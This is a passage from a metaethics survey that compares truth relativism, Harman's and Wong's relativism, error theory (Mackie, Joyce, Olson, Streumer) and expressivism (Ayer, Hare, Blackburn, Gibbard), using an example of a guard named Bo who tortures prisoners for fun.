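| Ann: "It is wrong." | Bo | True | False |
| Bo: "It is not wrong." | Ann | True | False |
| Bo: "It is not wrong." | Bo | True | True |

On Dreier's view, the truth of what Bo said doesn't depend on who is assessing it, so Ann should admit that it is true. On MacFarlane's view, she should call it false. In his review *Baghramian and Coliva, Relativism*, MacFarlane adds that an assertion is accurate, as assessed from some context, if what the speaker asserted is true as assessed from that context. So Ann can also call Bo's assertion inaccurate, instead of saying only that it was accurate for him.

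The views also differ about changes of mind. Suppose Bo once said that torture is not wrong, but later comes to loathe it. On Dreier's view, what he said was true, because of what he meant by "wrong" at the time. On MacFarlane's view, Bo can now say that he was mistaken. MacFarlane's view fits better with how people talk about their old moral opinions, such as an earlier approval of slavery.

On Max Kölbel's version, every thinker has a perspective and should not believe anything that is untrue relative to it. In *Faultless Disagreement*, he argues that two people can disagree without either being at fault. He lists moral value as a possible case but takes most of his examples from matters of taste, where he thinks the idea is most plausible. The idea is much less plausible when applied to Bo's belief that torture is not wrong. If Bo's perspective permits torture, he does not break Kölbel's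 rule by holding that belief. Ann can say that the belief is false, but she would probably also want to say that Bo is at fault.

Truth relativists also have to explain what property Ann attributes to torture. According to Suikkanen, it cannot be a relation to someone's standard, because that would turn the view into contextualism. It also cannot be an ordinary natural property, because torture would then have it or lack it no matter who was judging the act. A special property that acts have only relative to a standard would be as mysterious as Moore's non-natural properties.

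A common answer is to give up looking for a property and treat the content of Ann's claim as a set of "centred worlds". A centred world is a possible world with a position marked in it, like a map with a "you are here" arrow, and in this case a moral standard is marked too. The content of Ann's claim is the set of centred worlds whose marked standard forbids torture. Dreier points out that this is formally almost the same as his own account, since on both views the meaning of a moral sentence yields an ordinary claim about the world once we supply a moral system. He concludes that any real advantage for truth relativism, especially in explaining disagreement, must lie in how people use these contents.

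### Which group's code?

Dreier can say that the standard is the speaker's own, and MacFarlane that it is the assessor's. A relativist who appeals to a community's code has to say which community, because a person can belong to several, like Kagan's American Hindu in the Mob.

Harman can answer that people belong to an agreement by sharing its intentions, not by citizenship or residence. If Bo intends to keep to the guards' code and not to his country's, we should judge what he ought to do by the guards' code. Harman accepts that a person may be party to several agreements that conflict. His example is Sophocles' Antigone, who buries her brother against the king's orders. It can be true both that she ought to bury him, relative to one morality she accepts, and that she ought not to, relative to another.

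This answers the objection, but it will not satisfy Antigone, who wants to know what to do. Harman can tell her to look for the action that best fits her intentions and desires as a whole. If none fits best, he has no further moral fact to offer her.

The group can also consist of one person. Some pacifists think it would be wrong of them to fight in a war but refuse to say it is wrong of others. Harman takes this as evidence for his theory, since a person with a purely individual morality can make inner judgments only about himself or herself. But if everyone's morality were like that, implicit agreement would play no part in morality.

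### The dissident

Suppose Bo lives in Ann's country, where the moral code forbids torture, but he rejects that code. What authority does it have over him? A relativist could say that the code applies to Bo simply because he lives there. But etiquette also applies to guests who think it is nonsense, without automatically giving them a reason to obey. The relativist could instead say that a code has authority only over people who accept it, but then it has none over Bo.

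Harman takes the second option. On his account, to agree in the relevant sense is to intend to keep one's part of the agreement. People who intend to do something are already motivated to do it, which explains why those who accept the code are motivated to follow it. Someone who does not share the intention is outside the agreement, and in extreme cases is an outlaw or an enemy. The members may stop him, although the agreement may limit how they can treat outsiders. If Bo asks why he should join, Harman says he may or may not have reasons to.

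David Velleman wants local codes to have more force than this. In *Foundations for Moral Relativism*, he observes that people have lived by incompatible moral norms and that nobody has shown any one set to be universally valid. He does not think this proves relativism, but he thinks it raises the question of whether any morality would be valid if none were valid universally. Relativists, he thinks, need to show how a merely local morality could be. He answers that people need to make sense to themselves and to those they live with, which gives them reasons to act in ways their community can understand. On his view, a community's way of life can therefore be rationally binding on its members.

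This gives a dissident some reason to conform, even if he has never endorsed the code. But the reason is only as strong as his need for other people's understanding, and Bo may get all the understanding he needs from the other guards.

Some dissidents are unlike Bo, such as a lone abolitionist in a country that approves of slavery. If "wrong" means "contrary to what most people here accept", she is mistaken when she says that slavery is wrong. Dreier and MacFarlane avoid this result because her claim is true by her own standards. Harman avoids it in some cases because he thinks an agreement can have implications that most of its members have missed.

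### Moral progress

If people's moral claims are true relative to their own code, replacing one code with another seems to be only a change, not an improvement. Harman answers this objection with two imaginary societies that have long practised hereditary slavery.

In one of them, everyone accepts slavery, including the slaves. But other principles in the society's agreement, together with the facts, imply that nobody should own slaves. People do not notice because they believe a myth that slaves are less than human. Once someone exposes the myth, the conflict within the society's morality becomes obvious. Even relative to the old agreement, it was true that the owners ought to free their slaves, so abolition corrects a mistake.

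In the other society, no principle in the agreement counts against slavery. Harman thinks such a society is unlikely, since it is somewhat arbitrary to treat people differently because they were born slaves. But the owners' interests and attachment to custom might outweigh this arbitrariness, and then the owners might have no reason to change. The slaves could give them a reason by organising and threatening to revolt. We can call this society unjust and its slavery terrible, but Harman thinks we can't properly say that it was wrong of the owners to keep slaves.

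A revolt would give the owners a reason to free their slaves, but it seems to be the wrong kind of reason. If the army crushed the revolt, the reason would disappear, yet most people would still think abolition was just as much of an improvement.

MacFarlane's theory allows a simpler answer. Assessed by our standards, "slavery is not wrong" was false when slave owners said it, so by our standards people made moral progress when they stopped believing it. But if a free society came to accept slavery, its members could likewise call that change progress by their new standards.

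David Wong tries to find a test that does not depend on which side is judging. In *Natural Moralities* (2006), he argues that moralities have functions, such as helping people to cooperate and guiding them towards worthwhile lives, and that human nature limits which codes can do this well, though more than one can. He also thinks that people must be able to justify an adequate code to those who live under it, in terms of their interests and without falsehoods. A code that defends slavery with a myth fails this test, and so does one that does nothing for the slaves' interests. Wong therefore has an answer to Stojanovic's question about where the limits on moral frameworks come from.

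On Wong's view, a society can make progress by moving from an inadequate code to an adequate one, even if its old code contained no principle against slavery. For its code to be adequate, a country that celebrates torture for fun would have to justify the practice to the prisoners in terms of their own interests, which it could not do. But Bo may not care whether a code helps people to cooperate or whether anyone can justify it to his prisoners. He might then have no reason to give up his code, even though Wong would have a reason to call it inadequate.

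## Error theory: moral claims as systematically false

A country that celebrates torture would fail Wong's test, but Bo might have no reason to care. Error theorists think Ann means to rule that out when she says that torturing prisoners for fun is wrong. She implies that Bo has a reason to stop, whatever he wants and whatever code he accepts. Error theorists think nobody has reasons like this, so her claim is not true.

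The view resembles atheism. An atheist can agree that someone who says "God loves you" is trying to state a fact, but deny that there is a God to make it true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this comparison and divides the usual argument for error theory into two steps. The first is the conceptual claim that people who make moral claims presuppose that the world contains a certain thing. The second is that the world contains no such thing. A defender of Ann's claim can deny that she presupposes this thing or argue that it exists.

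### What Mackie denied

The term "error theory" comes from J. L. Mackie's *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977). Mackie thinks that most people, and most European moral philosophers since Plato, have taken values to be objective and prescriptive, meaning that values exist whatever anyone thinks of them and determine what people must do.

The philosopher R. M. Hare doubted that there was a real question about whether values are objective. He imagined one world that contains objective values and another that has lost them, with people in both caring about the same things, and he could see no difference between the two. Mackie replied that in the first world people could acquire a new concern just by finding something out. If Bo discovered there that torture was wrong, he would learn that concern for his prisoners was correct. In the second world he might also come to care about them, but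 only through a change in his feelings.

Mackie accepts some "oughts" that apply to people whatever they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mackie's Arguments for the Moral Error Theory* explains that these depend on an institution, such as chess or promising. He even finds it natural to say that a stranger's agony gives us a reason to help, whether or not we want to. But he thinks an institution makes this way of talking legitimate, and no one is logically required to join an institution. He rejects requirements that would hold even without institutions.

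### The argument from relativity

Mackie's first argument starts from the variety of moral codes. Some societies practise monogamy and approve of it, while others do neither. Mackie thinks people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. He finds this much easier to believe than the alternative, that some societies have perceived the truth about marriage while the perceptions of the rest are "seriously inadequate and badly distorted".

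One reply is that people in different circumstances apply the same basic principles, as drivers do when they keep left in England and right in France. Mackie thinks this covers only some cases, because people often react directly to a particular practice rather than judging it by a shared principle. Another reply is that moral opinions are converging. In Pomona College's *Cognitivist Error Theory* (2019), a set of lecture notes, one student suggests that societies are moving towards rules that promote human welfare, much as they have come to accept the same physics. Another student points to the very different treatment of women in Saudi Arabia and Sweden.

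The best reply to the argument from disagreement is probably Nagel's, that people disagree about ethics because so many of them have a stake in the answer. This explains the disagreement over slavery well, since slave owners had a great deal to gain from their opinion, but it works less well for disputes where neither side gains much.

Even if Mackie is right about why moral codes differ, his explanation does not favour error theory over relativism. Harman also thinks that people's moralities reflect how they live together, but he concludes that moral claims can be true relative to those moralities. To establish error theory, Mackie needs the further claim that ordinary moral judgments are about objective values.

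### The argument from queerness

Mackie gives more weight to the argument that objective values would be "queer", meaning strange. They would be unlike anything else in the universe, and we would need a special faculty to detect them. The second point depends on the first, since we would need a special faculty only if values themselves were unusual.

Mackie illustrates the strangeness with two examples. Plato thought that anyone who truly knew the Form of the Good would pursue it, whatever their other inclinations. Samuel Clarke, an eighteenth-century philosopher, thought that some actions fit some situations, so that a situation could itself require an action. If Clarke was right, a wrong act would have what Mackie calls "not-to-be-doneness" built into it.

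These illustrations suggest different arguments. If moral facts are strange because knowing them guarantees motivation, many people will deny believing in such facts, since they think someone can know that an act is wrong and not care. In *In Defense of Moral Error Theory* (2011), a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics*, Jonas Olson therefore prefers the argument that Clarke's example suggests, which is that it is strange for a fact by itself to count in favour of an act, regardless of anyone's desires, aims or roles.

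Realists often reply that numbers and logical truths are strange too. Nobody can see or touch the number seven, yet few people conclude that arithmetic is a mistake. Olson answers that mathematical facts, such as the fact that seven is prime, give nobody a reason to act, so they lack the one feature he finds strange in moral facts. This is a fair answer, so realists need to compare moral facts with something that gives people reasons and that error theorists also believe in.

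Another reply to error theory is that we are more certain that torture for fun is wrong than we could be of any philosophical theory about reasons. Dogramaci's defence of realism relies on a similar thought. Olson replies that we would feel certain even if nothing were morally wrong. Rules against harming and cheating help people trust each other and cooperate, and most people find it distressing to see others suffer. These facts explain why people believe so firmly that cruelty is wrong, without assuming that it is.

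If Olson's explanation is correct, our certainty is weaker evidence than it seems, but the belief could still be true. To show that it is false, error theorists still need their second step, and someone may reasonably doubt a controversial claim about reasons before doubting Ann.

### Why "theft is not wrong" can be true

Error theorists reject sentences that imply that something has a moral property, such as "Theft is wrong." They can accept other sentences that contain moral words. "Augustine believed that stealing pears is wrong" can be true, just as it can be true that somebody believed in unicorns. "Theft is not wrong" can also be true, for the same reason that "My dog is not a unicorn" is true.

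This makes error theory sound like a defence of theft, or of torture. Critics have also used it to argue that the theory contradicts itself:

1. According to error theory, "Torture is wrong" is false.
2. If a claim is false, its negation is true. So torture is not wrong.
3. Whatever is not wrong is permissible. So torture is permissible.
4. But "Torture is permissible" is also a moral claim, so according to error theory it is false.

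Walter Sinnott-Armstrong avoids the contradiction by limiting the theory to positive claims, such as claims about what people ought to do, and excluding claims about mere permissibility. But then everything seems to be permissible, which is itself a moral view, and Mackie insisted that his theory did not imply any.

Olson rejects step 3 instead. He thinks "not wrong" usually suggests "permissible" without entailing it, much as "some of the prisoners died" suggests that others survived. A speaker can cancel the suggestion by saying that torture is not wrong but not permissible either, because nothing has moral status.

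Olson's solution seems right if "permissible" means that a valid moral standard allows the act. A rock that rolls down a hill does nothing wrong, but nobody would say that morality permits it to roll. If "permissible" means only "not wrong", error theorists must accept that torture is permissible. But the rock's rolling is permissible in the same sense, so Bo can take little comfort from the word.

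The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies the same reasoning to the Nazis. Error theorists deny that the Nazis' actions were morally wrong, but they also deny that the actions were right or permissible. They can still despise the actions and fight against them. They can even say that people ought not to harm others, provided the "ought" is not a moral one.

Some error theorists call moral claims "untrue" instead of "false". P. F. Strawson thought that "The present king of France is wise" is neither true nor false, because there is no such king. If "Theft is wrong" fails in the same way, then "Theft is not wrong" presumably fails too, as "The present king of France is not wise" does. So whether "Theft is not wrong" is true depends on whether moral claims conceptually entail or presuppose an authority that error theorists think does not exist. Kalf, in a doctoral thesis on error theory,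 argues that entailment is hard to show and presupposition is easier.

### Joyce's master argument

Richard Joyce gives a more detailed argument in *The Myth of Morality* (2001). Applied to Bo, it runs roughly as follows:

1. If Bo morally ought not to torture prisoners, then he ought not to do so whatever he wants.
2. If Bo morally ought not to torture prisoners, then he has a reason not to.
3. So if Bo morally ought not to torture prisoners, he has a reason not to that holds whatever he wants.
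4. Nobody has reasons that hold whatever they want.
5. So it is not true that Bo morally ought not to torture prisoners.

"Reason" here means a real reason, not just a rule that mentions Bo. Joyce thinks that people who make moral claims want those claims to apply to others whatever they desire, as etiquette applies to guests, and to give them a real reason to act, as good advice does. On his view, they are trying to issue categorical imperatives that do not depend on any institution.

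According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of the book, Joyce thinks this combination is so central to morality that we would not understand someone as making moral claims without it. He compares moral talk to Polynesian talk of *tapu*, which outsiders take to be about a kind of pollution that does not exist. Outsiders do not then say that some things are *tapu* in a weaker sense.

Some critics reject this part of the argument. Finlay denies that ordinary moral claims involve any such commitment, and Bloomfield, in *Error Theory and the Concept of Morality*, objects that Joyce assumes a modern and peculiarly social conception of morality. Lewis thought there might be no fact to settle the matter. He said Mackie is right, strictly speaking, that nothing meets the conditions for being a value, but that something that meets most of them may count as one in a looser sense.

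Step 4 is at least as controversial. Joyce follows Bernard Williams in holding that a reason must be able to motivate the person who has it, and he argues that it can do so only if it is based on what the person already desires or has an interest in. The reviewer objects that a desire can also be a response to a reason. Bo might notice how much his prisoners suffer, realise that this is a reason to stop, and therefore want to stop. His new desire would help explain why he stopped, but it would not have given him the reason. This objection seems correct. It shows that Joyce cannot rule out such a reason just by pointing out that people need desires to act, though it does not prove that Bo has one.

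Joyce no longer relies so heavily on one argument. *How to Argue for the Error Theory*, a discussion of his book *Morality: From Error to Fiction* (2024), notes that he criticises both Mackie and his own earlier work for doing so. *Some Concerns about Richard Joyce's Morality* (Jaquet 2025) identifies three independent arguments in the new book. The first is that moral facts have no place in the natural world. The second is that moral intuitions are too unreliable to justify moral beliefs. The third is that moral facts require people to be morally responsible for what they do, and nobody is. Jaquet finds none of them persuasive, and objects that the first assumes that all facts are physical.

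### Where else the error might be

Joyce thinks people really do have reasons to act in ways that would serve their desires or interests. Olson allows less. He thinks "Alfred has a reason to drink hot lemonade" is true only if it means something like "Hot lemonade would soothe Alfred's throat." A footballer's reason not to pass to his own goalkeeper under pressure is just the fact that such passes tend to give the other team chances to score. A soldier has a reason to obey a general because obeying is part of a soldier's role. Olson accepts all these reasons because he can restate them as facts about means, rules and roles. He rejects irreducible reasons, which would remain after we had stated all such facts, and he thinks moral claims imply that people have them.

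In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), Bart Streumer argues that all normative judgments, including judgments about reasons, ascribe normative properties, and that no such properties exist. He argues that if wrongness existed, it would have to be identical to a property we could pick out in purely descriptive terms, because two predicates that necessarily apply to exactly the same things ascribe the same property. But he also argues that no normative property could be identical to a descriptive one. If both claims are true, nothing could be wrong.

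### Would there be reasons to believe anything?

If these arguments work against moral reasons, they may also work against reasons for belief. Fossils seem to give people a reason to believe that dinosaurs existed, even people who would much rather not believe it. If no reasons hold regardless of what people want, then nobody has a reason of this kind to believe anything, including error theory. Reasons for belief are therefore a better comparison for realists than numbers, because they seem strange in the same way as moral reasons, and it is hard to see how anyone could argue for anything without them.

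Joyce replies in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that someone can think that reasons for action depend on people's ends without thinking the same about reasons for belief. This is true, but an error theorist who objects that reasons independent of our ends would be too strange to exist must still explain why they are less strange when they are reasons for belief.

Olson treats reasons for belief like the reasons of footballers and soldiers. Suppose Ann believes that it is raining and that if it is raining, the match is off. A rule of logic requires her to believe that the match is off or give up one of those two beliefs. Olson thinks her reason to do so is just that the rule requires it. He says the same about the principle that we should prefer simpler theories, which his own case for error theory relies on. When he says there is reason to prefer error theory, he means only that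 it does better by the standards that scientists and philosophers commonly use.

If a realist refuses to accept those standards, Olson can say that she is breaking the rules of inquiry, much as a guest who ignores etiquette breaks its rules, but he cannot say that she has a real reason to follow them. Still, error theory does not refute itself, because a theory can be true, and an argument for it can be sound, even if nobody has an irreducible reason to accept it.

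Streumer accepts that there are no reasons for belief. He also thinks that nobody can believe something while believing that there is no reason to believe it. So nobody, including Streumer, can fully believe his theory. He does not count this against the theory, since our inability to believe something does not make it false. This inability may even explain why people find the theory so implausible.

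### Mackie's definition of "good"

Mackie denied that there are objective values, but he thought that many claims about what is good are true. Lossau (2022), in *Mackie and the Meaning of Moral Terms*, quotes Mackie's general definition, on which a good thing is "such as to satisfy requirements (etc.) of the kind in question". Mackie's examples include a carving knife, a sunset and weather that suits a potato-grower. In each case, he thinks, the good thing satisfies some requirements, wants or interests.

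"Good" is therefore relational for Mackie, and what it relates to can vary. Berker (2019) notes in *Mackie Was Not an Error Theorist* that Mackie says there can be objective evaluations in grading apples or awarding prizes at sheepdog trials. Once the judges have a standard, whether a dog meets it is a matter of fact.

Mackie thinks "good" has the same general meaning in ethics as elsewhere, but that the requirements it refers to are usually of a different kind. *Not Just Errors* (Moberger 2017) quotes him as saying that people who use the concept of objective moral value suppose there are requirements "which simply are there, in the nature of things". These would not be the requirements of any person or group, or even of God. Mackie thinks there are no such requirements, much as Pigden thinks the world does not demand that anything exist.

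Mackie had used a similar distinction in *Sidgwick's Pessimism* (1976) to side with Sidgwick against Moore over egoism. He argues that one can prove to an egoist that he should care about everyone's happiness only if the egoist says his own happiness is objectively good and not just good for him, which the egoist need not say.

### Was Mackie an error theorist?

Philosophers now use "error theory" for the view that no basic moral claim is true, and they usually attribute it to Mackie. But he spends the second half of his book defending moral views of his own. Harman jokingly compared this to disproving God's existence and then asking whether God is wise and loving.

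Berker argues that Mackie believed in moral values all along but thought they depend on people's desires, goals and decisions. By Berker's count, Mackie says 46 times that there are no objective values and 14 times that there are no objective *moral* values, but never says that there are no moral values. Mackie calls the claim to objectivity that people build into their moral judgments false, not the judgments themselves. He also calls his view "moral subjectivism", and in a later book he describes it as a reply to nihilism about value.

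Moberger thinks Mackie recognised two strands of moral talk, one that presupposes objective requirements, which Mackie considered an error, and one that does not. This would explain why Mackie says only that the claim to objectivity is "ordinarily" present in moral judgments. Ridge (2020), in *Reinventing Ethics*, develops this interpretation and illustrates it with the word "lucky". Some people use "lucky" for a lasting power to win bets, which nobody has. Others use it for someone who has done better than anyone could have expected, and many people are lucky in that sense. We can drop the first use and keep the second, and Ridge thinks Mackie wanted us to do the same with moral words.

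Other philosophers have tried to reconcile the two halves of the book without supposing that Mackie accepted any moral truths. Joyce suggests that Mackie wanted people to treat morality as a useful fiction. Olson suggests that he wanted them to keep their moral beliefs in everyday life but reject them when doing philosophy. Ridge finds both suggestions implausible. When Mackie mentions a useful fiction, he is describing people's existing belief that moral values are objective, and he repeatedly says he hopes they can argue about moral questions without that belief.

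Lossau agrees that Mackie did not set out to show that every moral claim is untrue, but doubts that Mackie took the opposite view. In one passage Mackie says that the assumption of objective values has become part of the "basic, conventional meanings of moral terms". In earlier work, he had used "basic meaning" for what determines whether a sentence is true. If he meant the same thing here, a moral sentence that includes the false assumption would be untrue. Lossau concludes that Mackie left the question open because he did not need to answer it. Mackie wanted to show that we cannot learn from studying moral language whether objective values exist, and for this it was enough that most moral judgments contain the error.

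Lossau's interpretation seems the safest, because Berker's counts are hard to explain if Mackie was trying to deny all moral truth, and the passage about meaning is hard to explain if he thought ordinary moral claims were true as they stood. On all these interpretations, Mackie thinks that some things are good relative to standards or interests, but nothing is good because of a requirement built into the world. The interpretations differ over whether any of the true relational claims are *moral*.

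### Ann and Bo according to error theorists

Joyce and Olson would say that Ann's claim is untrue. Bo's reply, "It is not wrong," is literally true if Ann's claim is false, but not if her claim is neither true nor false. If Bo means, as most people would, that torture is morally permissible, he is mistaken too.

Ann can still truly say that torture is bad for the prisoners and that it breaks her country's rules. Neither claim implies that Bo has a reason to stop if he does not care about the prisoners or the rules. Error theorists disagree about whether she should go on calling torture wrong. If Berker or Ridge is right about Mackie, he would let her keep using the word, and she could say something true with it, as long as she meant that torture violates requirements people have made and did not suppose that those requirements would hold if nobody had made them.

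## Expressivism: moral claims as attitudes and prescriptions

Error theorists think that when Ann says torturing prisoners for fun is wrong, she is trying to state a fact, but that there is no such fact. Expressivists think she is expressing disapproval, much as a football fan does by booing, and is not trying to state a fact about either torture or herself.

Expressivism is a form of non-cognitivism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Cognitivism vs. Non-Cognitivism*, non-cognitivists agree with error theorists that there are no moral properties, but they deny that this makes moral claims false, because people do not use those claims to ascribe properties. Similarly, a fan who boos the other team is not making a false claim about it.

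The same idea seems to avoid relativism. If Ann's sentence about torture does not describe it, then the sentence is not a description that leaves out "according to whom", and it cannot be true for her but false for Bo.

### Expressing and reporting

Expressivism is easily confused with simple subjectivism, on which Ann, in calling torture wrong, says that she disapproves of it. A. J. Ayer, in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936), uses boredom to separate the two. Someone who says "I am bored" reports a feeling. People can also express boredom through their tone and gestures while talking about something else, without saying that they are bored. These signs can be faked, but they cannot be false because they don't state anything.

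According to Dreier, a speaker must have the attitude that a moral sentence expresses to say it sincerely, but the sentence's truth does not depend on her having it. Ordinary descriptions work the same way. If Ann says that Mars is red without believing it, she is insincere, but what she says is still true.

| What Ann says | What she must have to be sincere | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
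| "Mars is red." | The belief that Mars is red | Mars being red |
| "I disapprove of torture." | The belief that she disapproves of it | Her disapproving of it |
| "Torture is wrong." | Disapproval of torture | Nothing, according to Ayer |

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have argued that expressivism cannot be kept distinct from subjectivism. Suikkanen's *The Subjectivist Consequences of Expressivism* sets out their argument. They claim that we have agreed to call something wrong only when we disapprove of it, so a speaker who sincerely calls something wrong must believe that she disapproves of it. They conclude that her sentence is true if that belief is true, as subjectivists think.

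Suikkanen finds the replies to this argument plausible. Michael Ridge points out that sincerely saying "grass is green" may require believing that one believes it, but the sentence is about grass. Dreier compares moral claims with orders. Someone can properly say "Open the door!" only if they are willing to command somebody, but nobody can infer "I have commanded something" from the order. In the same way, "I have at least one moral attitude" does not follow from "torture is wrong".

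### Ayer's exclamation marks

Ayer thought that a statement has factual meaning only if it is true by definition or could be tested by experience. He rejected simple subjectivism because people can say without contradiction that they sometimes approve of what is bad. He also rejected Moore's view because when two people's intuitions about goodness conflict, no observation can decide between them.

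Ayer concluded that "wrong" adds nothing to the factual content of a sentence. In his view, telling someone "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" is like saying "You stole that money" in "a peculiar tone of horror". The general claim that stealing money is wrong is like writing "Stealing money!!", where the exclamation marks show disapproval. He thought people also use moral words to arouse feelings and prompt action. "It is your duty to tell the truth" works almost as a command, while "It is good to tell the truth" is little more than a suggestion.

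Few philosophers now accept Ayer's test of meaning, partly because the test seems to fail its own standard. Later expressivists rely more on the link between moral judgment and motivation, which both they and speaker relativists can easily explain.

On Ayer's view, Ann can argue with Bo only by showing that he has the facts wrong or that he is applying his own principles inconsistently. If he has made neither mistake, she can only abuse him. She will think her values are better than his, but Ayer points out that this opinion is "itself a judgement of value", so he thinks no argument can support it.

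### Hare's universal prescriptions

R. M. Hare tried to give reasoning a larger role. According to Schroeder's *What is the Frege-Geach Problem?* (2008), Hare criticised earlier writers for treating moral sentences as exclamations or commands. He thought such sentences belong to a broader class of prescriptive language, which also includes ordinary imperatives.

Hare's mature view, universal prescriptivism, has two parts. First, a moral judgment entails an imperative. Someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to keep this promise" must also accept "Let me keep it", and will keep it if they can. Second, the speaker must accept the same imperative for every case with the same non-moral features, no matter who is in which position. Ordinary orders don't require this consistency, so a sergeant can send one soldier to clean the kitchen and spare another who is just like him.

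Suppose Bo says that guards ought to torture prisoners whenever it would amuse them. He must then accept the imperative "Let the guards torture me" for the case in which he is the prisoner, or withdraw his judgment. If he says only that torture is not wrong, he must still be willing to let the guards torture him in that case. This gives Ann an argument that does not depend on any moral facts.

But the argument does not work on everyone. Hare admitted that a fanatical Nazi might sincerely accept that he should die too if he turned out to be a Jew. Such a person would be monstrous but consistent. Bo could also escape the argument by giving up moral judgments and continuing to torture people.

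### "It would be wrong even if I approved"

Simon Blackburn's quasi-realism is an attempt to show that expressivists can say nearly everything realists say. Blackburn presents it in *An Ethical Dialogue* as a conversation between a realist, an expressivist and a quasi-realist. The realist insists that the people who ran the concentration camps were really evil. The quasi-realist agrees, and explains that "evil" expresses horror, while "really" signals that the judgment is not open to debate.

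Blackburn combines this with minimalism about truth, the view that calling a claim true adds nothing to making it. If Ann says "It is true that torture is wrong", she expresses the same disapproval as when she says "Torture is wrong". So Blackburn, unlike Ayer, lets her call moral claims true. Streumer (2025) explains in *Quasi-Realism for Realists* that expressivists can treat talk of moral beliefs and properties in the same way.

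A harder sentence for expressivists is "Torture would be wrong even if I approved of it". It sounds like a theory on which wrongness exists independently of attitudes. Blackburn reads it as a moral judgment, and his reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Ann imagines a situation in which she has come to love torture and the prisoners suffer just as much.
2. She asks herself what to think of torture in that situation, and she has to answer with the attitudes she has now.
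3. She now disapproves of torture because of what it does to prisoners, and her imagined enjoyment does not change that.
4. So she disapproves of torture in the imagined situation too, and she expresses this by saying that it would still be wrong.

If Ann said instead that torture is wrong only because she disapproves of it, she would express a different moral attitude, namely that the prisoners' pain matters only if it bothers her. She can reject that attitude without any theory about where wrongness comes from.

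Expressivists can also make sense of moral doubt. On one reading Streumer gives, when Ann says she could be mistaken about what is wrong, she expresses approval of being willing to revise her attitudes in response to new information. This avoids a problem for simple subjectivism, which implies that people are nearly infallible about what is wrong.

A realist may object that Ann wanted to say something about torture, not to add a further reaction to it. Blackburn replies that people see cruelty and are horrified, and that realists add an unnecessary step in which people must detect a further property of wrongness before they have reason to be horrified. This reply has some force, though realists can say that the cruelty itself makes the act wrong, so no one has to look for wrongness separately.

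### Gibbard's plans

Allan Gibbard holds that moral claims express plans rather than disapproval. When Cleo says, in Dreier's example, that Anthony ought to give battle, she expresses a plan to give battle if she is ever in Anthony's circumstances. Those circumstances include everything about Anthony that matters to the choice, even his being angry or an only child.

On Gibbard's account, when Ann says that Bo ought not to torture prisoners, she expresses a plan not to torture them if she were exactly in Bo's position, with his enjoyment of torture and his lack of sympathy. She knows she will never be Bo, but people often make such plans when they say "If I were you...". Gibbard's account of "wrong" is more complicated and involves, roughly, a plan to blame people for the act.

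### The lying brother

The most famous objection to expressivism is the Frege–Geach problem. Peter Geach and John Searle raised it independently in the 1960s, and Geach drew on Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the act of asserting it. Consider this argument:

1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your brother to lie is wrong.

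Anyone who accepts the premises must accept the conclusion. But a con man who sees nothing wrong with lying can still accept the second premise, so "lying is wrong" does not express disapproval in that premise. If the words change meaning between the two premises, the argument is invalid, just like inferring that Barclays is beside a river because it is a bank.

Hare replied that everyone faces a version of this problem. "This is green" does not assert that anything is green when it occurs inside "this is not green", yet "green" has the same meaning in both. Expressivists need a rule that determines the state of mind a complex sentence expresses from the states its simple parts express. Schroeder notes that this shows what a solution would look like but does not provide one, because the rule must also explain why valid arguments are valid.

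Minimalism about truth does not provide the rule. Woods's *The Frege-Geach Problem* adapts an example of Dreier's in which people greet Bob by saying "Bob is hiyo". We can stipulate that "'Bob is hiyo' is true" means the same as "Bob is hiyo", but we still don't know what "If Bob is hiyo, he is in Princeton" means.

In early work, Blackburn proposed that the second premise expresses disapproval of a combination of attitudes: disapproving of lying without disapproving of getting your brother to lie. If Ann accepts both premises but not the conclusion, she has the combination she disapproves of. Mark van Roojen objected that this makes too many arguments valid. On Blackburn's account, the second premise expresses the same attitude as "It is wrong to disapprove of lying and not disapprove of getting your brother to lie". But if that sentence replaces the second premise, the conclusion no longer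 follows. Someone who accepts the new premises but doesn't accept the conclusion does something she thinks is wrong, but she doesn't contradict herself.

Gibbard's solution uses hyperplans, imaginary plans so complete that they settle what to do in every possible situation. Real people leave most questions open, so he represents their states of mind by the sets of hyperplans they have not ruled out. The lying argument divides hyperplans into four groups:

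| Blame people for lying? | Blame people for getting a brother to lie? | Ruled out by |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither premise |
| Yes | No | Second premise |
| No | Yes | First premise |
| No | No | First premise |

Only the first group of plans is consistent with both premises, and every plan in it includes blaming people for getting a brother to lie, so the conclusion follows. Gibbard pairs hyperplans with possible worlds, which lets him handle sentences that mix moral and factual claims, such as "Lying is wrong or grass is green".

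The mathematics works, but expressivists also have to say which states of mind these sets represent. Nicholas Unwin showed how hard this is even for the word "not":

| What Jon thinks | In terms of disapproval |
|---|---|
| Jon does not think that lying is wrong. | Jon does not disapprove of lying. |
| Jon thinks that lying is not wrong. | ? |
| Jon thinks that not lying is wrong. | Jon disapproves of not lying. |

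"Jon thinks that lying is wrong" has three places for "not", but "Jon disapproves of lying" has only two, which leaves no counterpart for "Jon thinks that lying is not wrong". Blackburn supplies one with a separate attitude, tolerance, but then he has to explain why tolerating lying clashes with disapproving of it. Two beliefs clash when their contents are inconsistent. Tolerance and disapproval are instead different attitudes to the same thing, and Schroeder complains that expressivists merely assume that they conflict.

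In *Being For* (2008), Schroeder makes room for the missing "not" by splitting disapproval into an attitude, being for, and its content, blaming. When Jon thinks lying is wrong, he is for blaming people for lying, and when he thinks it is not wrong, he is for *not* blaming them for it. These attitudes clash because their contents are inconsistent, just as with beliefs. But to handle sentences that mix moral and descriptive claims, Schroeder has to treat "grass is green" as expressing being for proceeding as if grass is green. He concludes that even this version fails with more complicated language, such as tense and words like "possibly".

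Hybrid theorists avoid most of these difficulties by holding that moral sentences express a belief as well as an attitude. When Ann says that lying is wrong, she might express both a belief that lying violates people's rights and disapproval of anything that violates them. The belief then explains the logical relations between her moral sentences. But if Bo uses "wrong" to express a belief about a different property, the view begins to look like Dreier's speaker relativism with an attitude added.

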